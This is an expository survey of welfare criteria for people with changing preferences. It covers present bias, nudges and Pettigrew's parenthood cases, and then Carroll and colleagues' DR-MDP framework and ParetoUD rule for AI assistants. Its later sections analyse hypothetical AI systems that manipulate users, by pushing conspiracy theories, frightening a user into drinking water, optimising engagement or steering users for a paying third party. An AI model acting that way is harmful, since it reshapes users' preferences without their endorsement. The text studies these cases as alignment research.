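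Suppose periods are days, β is 0.95 and δ is 1, and compare a pleasure today with a larger one later. For the criterion to favour the later pleasure, that pleasure must be about 1.4 times as large after a week's delay, nearly five times as large after a month and about 135 million times as large after a year. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement. The vote among selves does much better on this example. If memories never count for more than the present, every self approves of waiting a year for a pleasure 6 per cent larger.

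The handicap is so severe because a sequence of choices can be arranged in so many ways. Someone could face a series of small daily decisions in which each day's self slightly favours her own day and gives up part of the eventual prize. If even one such sequence would end in the smaller pleasure, she sometimes chooses it when the larger one is available, so P* does not rank the two.

Bernheim and Rangel reasonably reply that P* leaves some options unranked because the person's choices conflict, and any rule that ranked more would overrule some of those choices. They also prove that P* leaves fewer gaps as the conflicts get smaller, and that it comes close to the ordinary ranking by a single utility function when the choices are nearly consistent.

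An incomplete ranking can still give useful numbers. Suppose someone would sell a lamp for 25 dollars after thinking of a low number and for 40 dollars after thinking of a high one. By both valuations, 45 dollars is enough compensation for losing the lamp and 20 dollars is too little. Amounts between 25 and 40 dollars are open to dispute.

An economist who wants a fuller ranking has to discard some of the choices, because adding more can never turn an unranked pair into a ranked one. Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding those in which the person misunderstood what she was choosing. For example, American visitors to London are injured because they look left before crossing the road, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. Their stepping in front of a lorry is not evidence that they wanted to. Evidence about attention, memory or brain function can identify such cases, and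 so can a simple test of what the person knew. Bernheim and Rangel think that discarding would be essential for a theory that tried to cover every conceivable situation, including those that confuse or manipulate the person.

Economists who favour requiring every self to agree are sceptical of following whichever choice the person makes most often. Nobody knows how to count the occasions, and she may be thinking most clearly on the rare ones when she chooses differently.

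Some of the naive planner's choices about when to write her report are good candidates for discarding. She wrote it in week 4 although she could have written it in week 1 or 2, so if we count all her choices, neither week beats week 4. But she passed up those weeks only because she wrongly believed, both times, that she would write the report the following week. If we discard the choices based on these false beliefs, weeks 1 and 2 both beat week 4, as they did in the vote.

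The sophisticated planner with her one coupon doesn't make this error. She knows what all four films are worth and what she would do each week, and she still sees the mediocre one. An economist who ranks the Depp film above it has to discard her choices because she made them one week at a time, which is much harder to defend than discarding a mistake.

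## Asking a person both before and after a nudge

The person with one film coupon has the same four weekly selves, with the same tastes, whichever film she sees. Her choice affects only how well each self does. Other choices change a person's tastes, so her later self may approve of the choice only because she made it. Legal scholars and philosophers have debated such cases in connection with nudges.

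A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people towards one option without removing the others or making them much harder to pick. A cafeteria nudges its customers if it lists its salads first, but not if it bans chocolate. Reminders and warnings can be nudges, and so can default rules, which set what people get if they do nothing. Thaler, who devised the planner and doer with Shefrin, made the idea popular with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They proposed that a nudge meant for people's own good should leave them better off "as judged by themselves".

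Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compared such a nudge to a GPS device, which finds a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to her. This is means paternalism, which interferes with how people pursue their ends, while ends paternalism also tries to replace the ends.

### Luke, Jonathan and Mary

People often judge a nudge the same way whether they are asked before or after it. In Sunstein's examples, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor sends him text messages, which he is glad to get. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits because he cannot bear the pictures of sick people that his government requires on cigarette packets. Each man would approve of his nudge both before and after it.

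Jonathan likes making phone calls while he drives. After a set of vivid warnings, he stops, is glad he did, and cannot imagine why anyone would call while driving. If he only learned facts from the warnings, he is like Alice reading a letter from her doctor, and the earlier Jonathan would have agreed with the later one once he knew those facts. If the warnings changed how much he cares about safety, his two selves disagree about the nudge. Sunstein acknowledged that the phrase "as judged by themselves" leaves open which self to ask.

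Mary has no preference between health plans before she is nudged. She likes and keeps whichever plan is her default, whether it is a cheap one with thin cover or an expensive one with fuller cover. Thomas cannot decide whether to have a risky operation, and he follows his doctor's advice whether the doctor dwells on the danger of refusing the operation or the danger of having it. Whichever way they are nudged, both will say the nudge left them better off.

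Sunstein concluded that in these cases somebody has to look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people usually pick when required to choose actively. He still found the test useful because it rules out some nudges. If an employer puts salads in plain view and a customer who used to enjoy heavier meals dislikes her salad, the nudge has failed. But he was uneasy about relying on later approval alone, and quoted the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

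### Nudging someone into parenthood

The difficulty grows with larger choices. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "transformative" if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. Philosophers most often discuss the example of becoming a parent.

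Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test gives no unique answer for such choices, because people might be happy with whichever life they got. They suggest that comparing welfare directly may settle the matter, but concede that there are serious questions about whether the two lives can be measured against each other. Their proposal for parenthood resembles Sunstein's for Mary's health plan, but it is harder to carry out because becoming a parent can change the standards by which a person judges her life, which an insurance plan usually does not.

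Richard Pettigrew thinks the test can also give a definite answer that is wrong (*Nudging for changing selves*, 2023). In his more exact version of the test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards, given ample time, all the relevant evidence, unlimited powers of reasoning, and freedom from bias and temptation. Whoever plans the nudge works out what she would say instead of asking her, so the test can cover nudges that work only on people who do not notice them. She must be glad of the nudge itself as well as the choice it led to, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

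Pettigrew then imagines a person with no children who is deciding whether to adopt. She slightly prefers to stay as she is, for the sake of her friendships, her volunteering and her money. From talking to parents, she knows that if she adopted, she would probably love the child so much that she would prefer life with the child. He calls this case Happy Parent. The same tests apply to a second case, Unhappy Parent, in which she slightly prefers adopting, but becoming a parent would make her rate that life far lower, and the childless alternative lower still.

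Pettigrew gives numbers for how much each self values each life.

| Self | Happy Parent: child-free life | Happy Parent: parent's life | Unhappy Parent: child-free life | Unhappy Parent: parent's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| After staying child-free | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |

Suppose a government nudges the person in Happy Parent to adopt. Beforehand she values parenthood at 8 and her present life at 12, so the nudge would fail a test based only on her earlier values. Afterwards she values parenthood at 128 and the alternative at 4, so the nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test. A nudge to stay child-free would also pass, since she would go on preferring that life by 12 to 8. Paul and Sunstein describe this indeterminacy. Pettigrew objects that the government has pushed her towards an end she did not have, knowing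 that the push would give her that end, and a means paternalist can't accept this.

The idealised conditions don't help, because they remove errors and temptations, and her love for the child is neither. In an earlier blog post, *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew observed that even subliminal messages or long emotional blackmail might pass the test, because she might now value the outcome so highly that she is happy the government used them.

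Fabian and Dold (2022) raise a similar objection in *Agentic preferences*, using a much smaller nudge as the example. Some researchers recommended smaller cafeteria plates to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food, and argued that customers were just as satisfied afterwards. But plates also signal how much it is normal to eat, so the smaller ones may have introduced a bias where there was none. Fabian and Dold would rather rely on preferences that a person has tested by acting on them, noticing how she feels and adjusting. That would protect the customers better than a satisfaction survey, but it gives little guidance about adoption, which nobody can try out and then adjust.

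### Asking twice

The obvious fix is to count a nudge as legitimate only if the person would approve of it, under the idealised conditions, both before and after it happens. This is a unanimity test between her earlier and later selves, and the baseline is whatever she would have chosen without the nudge.

The nudge to adopt in Happy Parent now fails because the earlier self vetoes it. The later self's veto matters too, because without it the push into poetry would pass for Derek in Carroll and colleagues' example.

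Pettigrew connects the one-sided test with a kind of reasoning that the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has criticised, in which someone does a thing because she'll be glad she did it. This seems sensible enough when it gets her off the sofa for a run. In another example, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, but the risk will disappear if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and prefer having had that child to any other, including the healthy one she would have had instead. Her being glad afterwards is a terrible reason to conceive now. Asking her beforehand rules out a nudge to do so, because today she much prefers to wait.

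Unhappy Parent is a counterexample to requiring approval both before and after a nudge. Before adopting, the person values parenthood at 128 and being child-free at 120. After adopting, she values them at 12 and 8. The nudge to adopt therefore passes, but it leaves her with a life she values at 12 instead of one she would have valued at 120. Pettigrew thinks she would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret, which seems right if the numbers are meaningful.

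The test misses this because each self only compares the two lives with each other. Adopting lowers her opinion of both by almost the same amount, so she still ranks them in the same order. Anyone who wanted her later approval could get it by making the alternatives look worse to her, without making her life any better.

### Local and global utility

Pettigrew keeps both questions but changes which utility the person uses to answer them. Her local utility for a life is how much she values it by the standards she holds at one time, and all the numbers in the table are local utilities. She should instead decide by her global utility, which is a weighted average of the local utilities of her past, present and future selves, with weights that she sets within certain moral limits.

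For each possible life, he takes only the selves who would exist in that life and asks how much each of them values it. In his example, the earlier self gives herself a weight of ¾ and the later self ¼. In Happy Parent, the global utility of adopting is then

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

and that of staying child-free is 12, since both selves in that life value it at 12. In Unhappy Parent, adopting gets

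¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

and staying child-free gets 120. If the later self in turn gives ¾ to herself and ¼ to her predecessor, adopting comes to 98 against 12 in Happy Parent and 41 against 120 in Unhappy Parent, so she agrees with her earlier self both times.

| Test | Happy Parent: nudge to adopt | Unhappy Parent: nudge to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Before only, local utility | fails | passes |
| After only, local utility | passes | passes |
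| Before and after, local utility | fails | passes |
| Before and after, global utility | passes | fails |

Changing to global utility reverses both verdicts of the two-sided test. It blocks the nudge into an unhappy life, as Pettigrew wanted, but it also permits the nudge in Happy Parent, a case he had used against Thaler and Sunstein as an example of an illegitimate nudge. He accepts this because, in his view, someone who gives her future selves some weight already has a reason to adopt, even if her present tastes favour not adopting. The government would then be serving an end she has, though perhaps not one she would recognise if asked what she wanted.

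The verdicts don't depend much on the exact weights. With Pettigrew's numbers, the earlier self would have to give the later self less than about 3 per cent of the total weight to reject adoption in Happy Parent, and less than about 7 per cent to favour it in Unhappy Parent.

They depend heavily on the scale, however. Suppose the parent in Unhappy Parent uses numbers ten times larger, valuing the two lives at 80 and 120 instead of 8 and 12. Her ranking and the ratio between the values stay the same. But adopting now has a global utility of 126 beforehand and 122 afterwards, both above 120, so the nudge passes. The local version of the test uses only each self's ranking, which is the advantage economists claimed for unanimity. Pettigrew's version requires a common scale on which 12 from a parent means a tenth of 120 from a person without children. He assumes such a scale exists, and his case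 for the test depends on that assumption.

His version is also less like a vote than it seems, because both answers draw on the same local utilities. The earlier and later selves can disagree only if they weight those utilities differently, so if her weights never changed, the second question would be redundant.

### What a planner would have to know

Pettigrew admits the weights are hard to discover. A government could listen to what people say about their future selves, look at their past choices, and compare them with other people. If someone says she doesn't recognise herself in the parent she would become, she probably gives that parent little weight.

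Many people have never set any weights, but Pettigrew does not think this leaves a government free to choose for them. The usual appeal to autonomy doesn't explain why, because some liberals hold that a person's ends are her own if she endorses them on reflection, and the new parent endorses hers. He objects instead that the nudge is an abuse of power, and compares it to compulsory party propaganda in schools. A government may nudge someone only if it has strong evidence that she would have set weights that led her to approve both before and after. Any such evidence will mostly be statistical, based on what similar people have decided.

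The earlier self may also be unable to give a fully informed answer. The idealised conditions supply her with all the relevant evidence, but if parenthood is transformative in Paul's sense, nobody can tell her beforehand what it is like. Sebo and Paul (2021) say in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that such experiences change what people care about in ways they cannot fully anticipate. Pettigrew's examples avoid the problem by stipulating the later values. A real government, or a real person thinking about adoption, would have to guess them.

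The two-sided test with local utilities can also block nudges that many people would want to allow. Jonathan's warnings fail the test if he knew the risks and enjoyed his calls. The warnings also protect other drivers, which is a good reason for them, but that reason cannot come from his judgments about himself.

Suppose an employee pays £140 a month into her pension and a nudge would raise this to £200. Her retired self would approve, but Pettigrew notes that if later approval were enough, almost any sacrifice for the future would pass the test. If her working self cares very little about retirement, she will refuse, and the planner has to decide whether such steep discounting is an error that the idealised conditions should remove. Pettigrew would nearly always go by the employee's own view of what is rational, unless she holds it because of misleading evidence. He thinks a government that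 believes everyone must save should pass a law rather than use a nudge.

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, argues that a nudge need not replace an earlier preference with a later one. It changes the context in which someone judges, and her judgment may change again in the next context. Thomas agrees to his operation because his doctor has stressed the danger of refusing. Shortly before surgery, he might read a medical website that stresses the danger of the operation, and wish he had said no. The idealised conditions are supposed to reveal a stable underlying preference, but Sugden denies that psychology gives any reason to think there is one. If he is right, asking Thomas twice is not enough, because each answer depends on what he has just heard or read.

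## Unanimity as a condition on what an AI system may do

A nudge happens once, so a planner can ask the person about it before and after. With an AI assistant that talks to Alice every day, there is no clear before and after, because each reply may change her a little and the next reply depends on how she has changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore applied the unanimity test to everything the assistant would do, and required every self that Alice could become to agree.

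Carroll and colleagues wanted a rule that would allow some steering, since a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot is useful mainly because it changes its user. Most other researchers on this problem had tried to remove an AI system's incentives to influence people. Sorting good influence from bad would take a theory of legitimate influence, which philosophers still debate. Carroll and colleagues instead asked only whether each of the person's possible selves would think her at least as well off as if the system did not exist.

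### A decision problem with a changing judge

Engineers often describe a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total score over a fixed horizon of H steps.

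Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, written θ. The transition function becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person is in state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and the person. The single reward function becomes a family of them, with one R_θ for each θ in a set Θ. Carroll and colleagues include in Θ only reachable cognitive states, meaning those that could occur under at least one policy.

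Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. January Alice can therefore score a burger that June Alice eats. A self's opinion of a policy π is the total she would expect to give it over all H steps:

EU_θ(π) = E_π [ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

The θ in this sum stays the same at every step, even if the person changes many times.

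In a DR-MDP, both the manipulated and the unmanipulated Alice can judge how the assistant treats her after the manipulation. It would be simpler to treat her state of mind as part of the state of the world and keep one reward function, but the engineer would still have to decide which self scores each step. The obvious choice is the self present at that step, which would make the manipulated Alice the only judge of how the assistant treats her from then on.

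When one policy is best by every reachable reward function, the system can follow it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists. Somebody then has to decide how to count the selves' judgments. Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has chosen a way to score whole histories, an ordinary MDP whose states include the history gives the same answers, so the difficulty lies in choosing how to score them.

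### Better than nothing by every account

The inaction policy, π_noop (for "no operation"), does nothing at every step. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, or UD, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

This is the unanimity test with inaction as the baseline. A policy can pass and still influence the person, as long as no self would have preferred inaction. Carroll and colleagues define influence as changing the course her reward functions would take under inaction, or the probability of each course.

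The test alone allows a system to do nothing even when it could help everyone. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require the policy to be Pareto efficient among the UD policies, meaning that no other UD policy is a Pareto improvement on it. They call the combined rule ParetoUD. Under this rule, a system may do nothing only if no policy is a Pareto improvement on inaction.

The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if nobody involved would do better by walking away. If a seller thinks her bicycle is worth £150 and a buyer thinks it is worth £200, any price between those two figures is individually rational. The comparison is less exact for a person's earlier and later selves, because June Alice can't walk away from a deal that the assistant made with January Alice. The designer therefore has to work out whether she would have wanted to.

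Carroll and colleagues also present the UD test as a generalisation of Pettigrew's two-sided test for nudges, extended from one nudge to a long series of actions. They note that Pettigrew's test uses each self's global utility, while the UD test uses each self's own reward function, which is closer to what Pettigrew calls local utility. The nudge to adopt in Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent case would therefore pass the UD test, as it passed the local version of his test. ParetoUD would require the nudge, since every self prefers it to inaction.

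### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. At each step it either shows him some, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores a step at 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories, even if he would be a conspiracy theorist by then. Influenced Bob scores a step at −100 if the system does nothing and 100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. The totals over three steps are as follows.

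| Policy | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | −300 |
| Show conspiracy theories once | −80 | −100 |
| Show them twice | −190 | 100 |
| Show them every time | −300 | 300 |

Natural Bob thinks the best policy is never to show conspiracy theories, and influenced Bob thinks it is always to show them, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. Each showing leaves natural Bob 110 worse off than inaction would and influenced Bob 200 better off. Natural Bob would veto any policy with even a small chance of showing them, so inaction is the only policy ParetoUD allows, however many steps there are.

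This seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Because her numbers match Bob's, under ParetoUD the trainer should leave her on the couch.

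Many people would want different verdicts in the two cases. They might say that energised Diana is closer to the person she wants to be, while influenced Bob is the product of manipulation. Others would say that a tired person is entitled to her evening. Either way, an AI system cannot nudge Diana and leave Bob alone if its rule uses only the numbers in the model. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right way to resolve a disagreement between selves may depend on facts outside the model.

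### Taylor's two careers

Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system acts once. It can convince Taylor to become a cook, convince Taylor to become a teacher, or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. Each option leads to a different self, and the three selves rank the outcomes differently.

| Self | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | cook and teacher equally | | stuck |
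| Taylor as a cook | cook | teacher | stuck |
| Taylor as a teacher | teacher | cook | stuck |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about the best career. But all three selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. Steering Taylor towards either career therefore passes the test and is Pareto efficient. Inaction also passes, but it is not efficient. A system that follows ParetoUD must steer Taylor, which makes this example the clearest contrast with Bob's.

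ParetoUD doesn't determine which career to choose. A coin toss between the two would also satisfy it, because any change in the odds would be better for one future Taylor and worse for the other. If a cookery school paid the system's developer for new students, the system could steer every Taylor towards cooking and still comply. Carroll and colleagues suggest that further research might use methods from voting theory to divide the gains fairly among the selves. They kept Pareto efficiency because, like the economists' criterion, it needs no common scale for the selves' scores.

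### A frightened man drinks more water

Carroll and colleagues apply ParetoUD to five examples besides Taylor's case. The rule leads to inaction or the default in four of them, which concern Bob, Diana, the would-be poet Derek, and a news feed that shows ordinary news by default but could show clickbait instead.

In the fifth, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for, so he aims for two and drinks one. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two, the amount he originally wanted. His original self's score for a day then rises from −1 to 0, but his frightened self gives the same two units −5, because he has missed his new target and is anxious.

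Frightening Charlie nevertheless passes the test, and ParetoUD recommends it. The anxious Charlie would score a day with one unit of water even lower than a day with two. His anxiety lowers both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. As in Unhappy Parent, the system has made one of the person's selves miserable, but that self still ranks the policy above inaction. Carroll and colleagues marked this result as hard to assess. A system that added up how Charlie felt on each day would leave him alone.

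The unanimity test is therefore not always the most cautious rule. It rules out any outcome that one of the person's selves ranks below inaction, but it can still let her become someone who is unhappy with every outcome.

### What the other rules can do to a self

Carroll and colleagues compare ParetoUD with seven other rules an AI system could follow. They claim that each of the seven can lead to a policy that leaves some self worse off than if the system did not exist, and they give examples of this for six.

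| Rule | Who judges each step | Case in which a self does worse than under inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | the self at the start | Derek, pushed into a poet's life he then dislikes |
| Final reward | the self at the end | Bob, turned into a conspiracy theorist |
| Privileged reward | one self chosen by the designer | Bob, if the designer chooses influenced Bob |
| Real-time reward | the self present at that step | Bob, over three steps or more |
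| Myopic reward | the self present, with no thought for later steps | a reader given clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | the selves who would exist without the system | Derek again |
| Constrained real-time reward | the self present, as long as the system doesn't alter how the person changes | none in the five examples |

The constrained rule leads to inaction or the default in all five examples, but it is easy to construct a case where it fails. Suppose a 20-year-old would like a tattoo but would never get round to it without her assistant. By 30 she will dislike tattoos whether or not she has one. Booking the appointment doesn't alter how her tastes change, so the constraint allows it, and her present self scores it highly. Her 30-year-old self would rather the assistant had never existed. So the claim holds for all seven rules.

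These cases show only that such harm is possible, which is unsurprising, since a rule that ignores a self's judgment at some step will sometimes go against it. The disagreement is over whether each of these selves should have a veto. Someone who thinks influenced Bob's judgment is worthless won't mind a rule that leaves him worse off by that judgment, and will object only when natural Bob is worse off.

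### Computing a policy that passes

Carroll and colleagues mostly set aside how to compute such a policy, and they suspected that ParetoUD would be one of the two hardest of their eight rules to optimise. They express ParetoUD as a score that gives a policy one point for each self who accepts it and one more if it is Pareto efficient. This score identifies the right policies but doesn't help find them. If the model is small and fully known, the standard technique of linear programming can find one. Carroll and colleagues do not give the derivation below.

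The test first lists every cognitive state that can be reached from the starting point through the possible actions. It then calculates b_φ, the score each self φ would have under inaction. Here φ is the self who is judging, and θ is the state the person is in at the time.

Next, describe a policy by how often it leads to each situation. Let x_t(s, θ, a) be the probability that at step t the world is in state s, the person is in state θ and the system takes action a. These numbers can't be negative, and at step 0 they must add up to 1 at the starting point. At every later step, the probability of being in a situation must equal the probability of arriving there from the step before:

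Σ_a x_{t+1}(s′, θ′, a) = Σ_{s,θ,a} x_t(s, θ, a) · T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Any set of numbers that meets these conditions describes a policy. Dividing x_t(s, θ, a) by the total for that situation gives the probability that the system takes action a there.

Each self's judgment of the policy is now a simple weighted sum. If r_φ(s, θ, a) is the score that self φ expects to give action a in that situation, then

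EU_φ = Σ_{t,s,θ,a} x_t(s, θ, a) · r_φ(s, θ, a)

The unanimity test adds one linear condition for each self, EU_φ ≥ b_φ. The last step is to give each self a positive weight w_φ and maximise Σ_φ w_φ · EU_φ subject to all the conditions. The sum and the conditions are linear in x, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can find the maximum.

A solution always exists, because inaction meets every condition and the total score has an upper limit. If every weight is above zero, the solution is also Pareto efficient, because any passing policy that was at least as good for every self and better for one would have a higher weighted total. If June Alice had a weight of zero, the solver could miss a gain for her that made no other self worse off. Because the problem is linear, every efficient policy that passes also maximizes the weighted total for some set of positive weights.

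Suppose each evening Alice's assistant can arrange a salad, arrange a burger or leave her to find her own dinner. Compared with leaving her alone, January Alice scores a salad at 3 and a burger at −4, while June Alice scores them at −2 and 12. Neither dinner is acceptable to both selves, but the test applies to the whole policy, and some weekly plans that mix salads and burgers pass.

| Plan for seven evenings | January Alice | June Alice | Passes |
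|---|---|---|---|
| 7 salads | 21 | −14 | no |
| 6 salads, 1 burger | 14 | 0 | yes |
| 5 salads, 2 burgers | 7 | 14 | yes |
| 4 salads, 3 burgers | 0 | 28 | yes |
| 3 salads, 4 burgers | −7 | 42 | no |

With equal weights, the solver picks four salads and three burgers. If January Alice's weight is three times June Alice's, it picks six salads and one burger. Multiplying all of June Alice's scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying her weight by ten. Either change could move the choice from one passing plan to another but could never make a failing plan pass, so the weights matter far less than they would in a rule that only added up the scores.

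The same feature lets a system combine something harmful with something useful. Suppose Bob's system can also save him money, and each of his selves scores each step spent on this at 40 more than inaction. Over four steps, saving him money every time would gain each self 160. If the system instead saved him money three times and showed him conspiracy theories once, natural Bob would gain 120 and lose 110, leaving him 10 better off than under inaction, and influenced Bob would gain 320. Both policies pass and are efficient. With equal weights, the solver picks the second because its total is 330 rather than 320.

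Natural Bob would refuse the conspiracy theories if he could keep the savings without them, but the test compares each policy only with inaction. A designer could fix this by requiring every self to accept each action separately. That would also rule out all of Alice's mixed weeks, including the one with five salads, which both of her selves like.

The calculation resembles work on multi-objective MDPs, in which a system pursues several goals at once. Rodriguez-Soto notes in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that most methods merge the goals into one number, although nobody has a general account of which ways of merging them guarantee that a best policy exists. The method above avoids this problem because it adds the scores linearly in a finite model. Carroll and colleagues distinguish DR-MDPs from multi-objective problems because in a DR-MDP the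 system's actions affect which selves come to exist. This makes little difference to the calculation under ParetoUD, since every reachable self counts, even if the chosen policy never brings her about.

Size is a bigger obstacle. A model with 100 steps, 1,000 world states, 50 cognitive states and 20 actions has 100 million unknowns, and modeling a chatbot's possible conversations would take far more.

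The designer would also need to know each self's reward function and how the person moves from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn both from many people. Researchers would group people who are in the same cognitive state, learn one reward function for each group, and estimate the transitions from records of how people change. This assumes that different people can share a cognitive state and change in the same way, that researchers can tell from the records which state each person was in, and that the sample is varied enough to include every self that matters. In a 2022 study of recommender systems, Carroll and other colleagues did something similar with simulated users.

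The system must also stick to its policy. Strotz's consumer abandons her plan because her later self takes control, whereas Carroll and colleagues assume an AI system can commit to a plan as long as the person can't switch it off. If June Alice can switch off her assistant on a salad night, the five-salad week may turn into two burgers and nothing else, which January Alice would have vetoed. A designer could model the off switch by making the transitions depend on whether Alice is likely to use it, but then some plans that pass the unanimity test when the switch is ignored would no longer be available.

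### Too cautious to use

Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD overly conservative and doubt that anyone would want to use it. They find that every rule they compare either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too risk-averse to be practical. Designers must therefore choose between a system that helps only when every self agrees, and so may do nothing, and one that relies on contested judgments about which influence is acceptable.

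They add that if only inaction passes the test, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. This seems reasonable for Bob's system, which can only show him conspiracy theories. The advice is harder to accept for Diana's trainer, since people willingly pay for someone to push them to exercise.

The evidence that the rule is too cautious comes from very small models. Bob's system and Diana's trainer each have one action besides doing nothing, so the selves have nothing to trade. A real assistant can do thousands of things, and some of them will please every self. As the savings example shows, it may then be able to combine these with an action that one self strongly dislikes. But a real person has many more reachable selves than Bob does, and each one adds a possible veto. Carroll and colleagues' examples don't show which effect would be stronger, because in them the system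 has at most two actions besides doing nothing and the person has at most three selves.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers treat the way people's evaluations change as part of what an AI system should be aligned with. It discusses both DR-MDPs and ParetoUD, and argues that ParetoUD's tendency towards inaction shows how robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality" unless designers add some structure for judging changes in preferences. Taylor's case is an exception to this tendency, since there the rule requires the system to act. Charlie's case supports the demand for more structure, because all of his selves prefer a policy of frightening him over one of doing nothing, and the test does not count the fear against that policy.

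## Letting one self decide

A designer who dislikes the result of the vote on Charlie could let a single self judge instead. One judge can compare any two policies, which a group with vetoes often can't, and many economists already work this way. But the designer then has to explain why that self should overrule the others.

### The long-run self

Economists who study present bias often judge a person's choices by her long-run utility. They take the β-δ formula and set β to 1, so that the present gets no special weight:

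long-run utility = u(1) + δ·u(2) + δ²·u(3) + …

O'Donoghue and Rabin did much to make long-run utility a usual standard. A self looking ahead from a date when nothing is yet at stake discounts every later satisfaction by the same β, so her ranking of plans is the same as the ranking by long-run utility. Caliendo and Findley include such a self in their models at period 0, when she neither consumes nor decides anything. They describe the idea behind the standard as helping people reach the goals they had before a self-control problem got in the way.

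A good argument for long-run utility is that each self already applies it to the selves after her. With β at ½, the week-1 self counts the films of weeks 3 and 4 at half their value, so she weights the two equally, and so does the week-2 self. Only the week-3 self gives the week-3 film extra weight. Long-run utility removes each self's favouritism towards her own week. Under it, the best plan is the one the consistent planner followed, which was to write the report in week 1 and save the coupon for week 4.

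Asheim notes the complaint that this standard may not respect the person's own preferences, and his example of an endlessly postponed task shows why. By long-run utility, the task is worth 3 if she does it at once, 2.4 if she waits one stage and 1.92 if she waits two, yet at every stage she would rather wait one stage. By the long-run standard, that preference is always a mistake. Most people would agree if the task were a tax return, but it is less clear which view to trust when the thing postponed is a pleasure.

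The correction also works only if the selves share a utility function and differ over timing. It works for hungry Alice, but Derek's two selves disagree about whether a poet's life is any good, and no value of β would settle that disagreement.

In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 dual-self model, a patient long-run self is present at every moment, alongside a series of impulsive short-run selves, much like Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doers. Asheim calls the long-run self's utility the obvious welfare criterion in such models. If the long-run self cares how each short-run self fares, as the planner does, its judgment takes every self into account.

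It is unclear whether people contain such a self. Asheim points out that, without uncertainty, a dual-self model predicts that a person does a task at once or never. Real procrastinators often do it late, after expecting to do it earlier. The model can explain them only by assuming that the environment is uncertain and that the person has biased beliefs about it. This is an awkward gap in a model meant to explain lapses of self-control, though it doesn't refute the model.

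Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a related model in 2022 for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see next online. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, each user has impulsive "system 1" preferences and reflective "system 2" preferences, and the two can conflict. Engagement (clicks and viewing time) partly reflects the impulsive preferences, so a platform that only maximises engagement will often fail to serve the user's welfare, which the model equates with satisfying system 2 preferences.

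Suppose a user watches five documentaries in an evening if the platform offers those, or 20 prank clips if it offers those instead. Her reflective side values each documentary at 4 and each clip at −1. The clips produce four times the engagement, but their total value is −20, compared with +20 for the documentaries. If she had instead done 20 short language lessons that she valued at 3 each, the count would also be 20, so the platform can't distinguish the lessons from the clips by how many she finished.

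The model gives a clear reason to distrust engagement figures, but it assumes that the reflective side is right. That assumption seems safe for prank clips but is harder to apply to Diana, who might decide on reflection that she has earned her evening on the couch. The model is also about conflict between two sets of preferences, while Carroll and colleagues study preferences that change. If a platform persuaded the user's reflective side to approve of prank clips, the platform would score better by the model's standard even though her viewing had not changed.

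### The first self

In three of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compare, one self scores every step. Initial reward uses the first self, final reward uses the last self, and privileged reward uses a self the designer picks.

Initial reward is easiest to defend for a request like Alice's in January, which is the same kind of instruction Ulysses gave his crew. People who know they won't keep to a plan often look for an outside enforcer, and Carroll and colleagues compare an AI assistant to such an enforcer.

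Critics object that the self who gave the instruction is gone by the time June Alice has to eat the dinner. Caliendo and Findley quote the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who complained of a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". They also quote Ariel Rubinstein, who called the choice of standard arbitrary and asked why welfare should be judged by the first self's utility.

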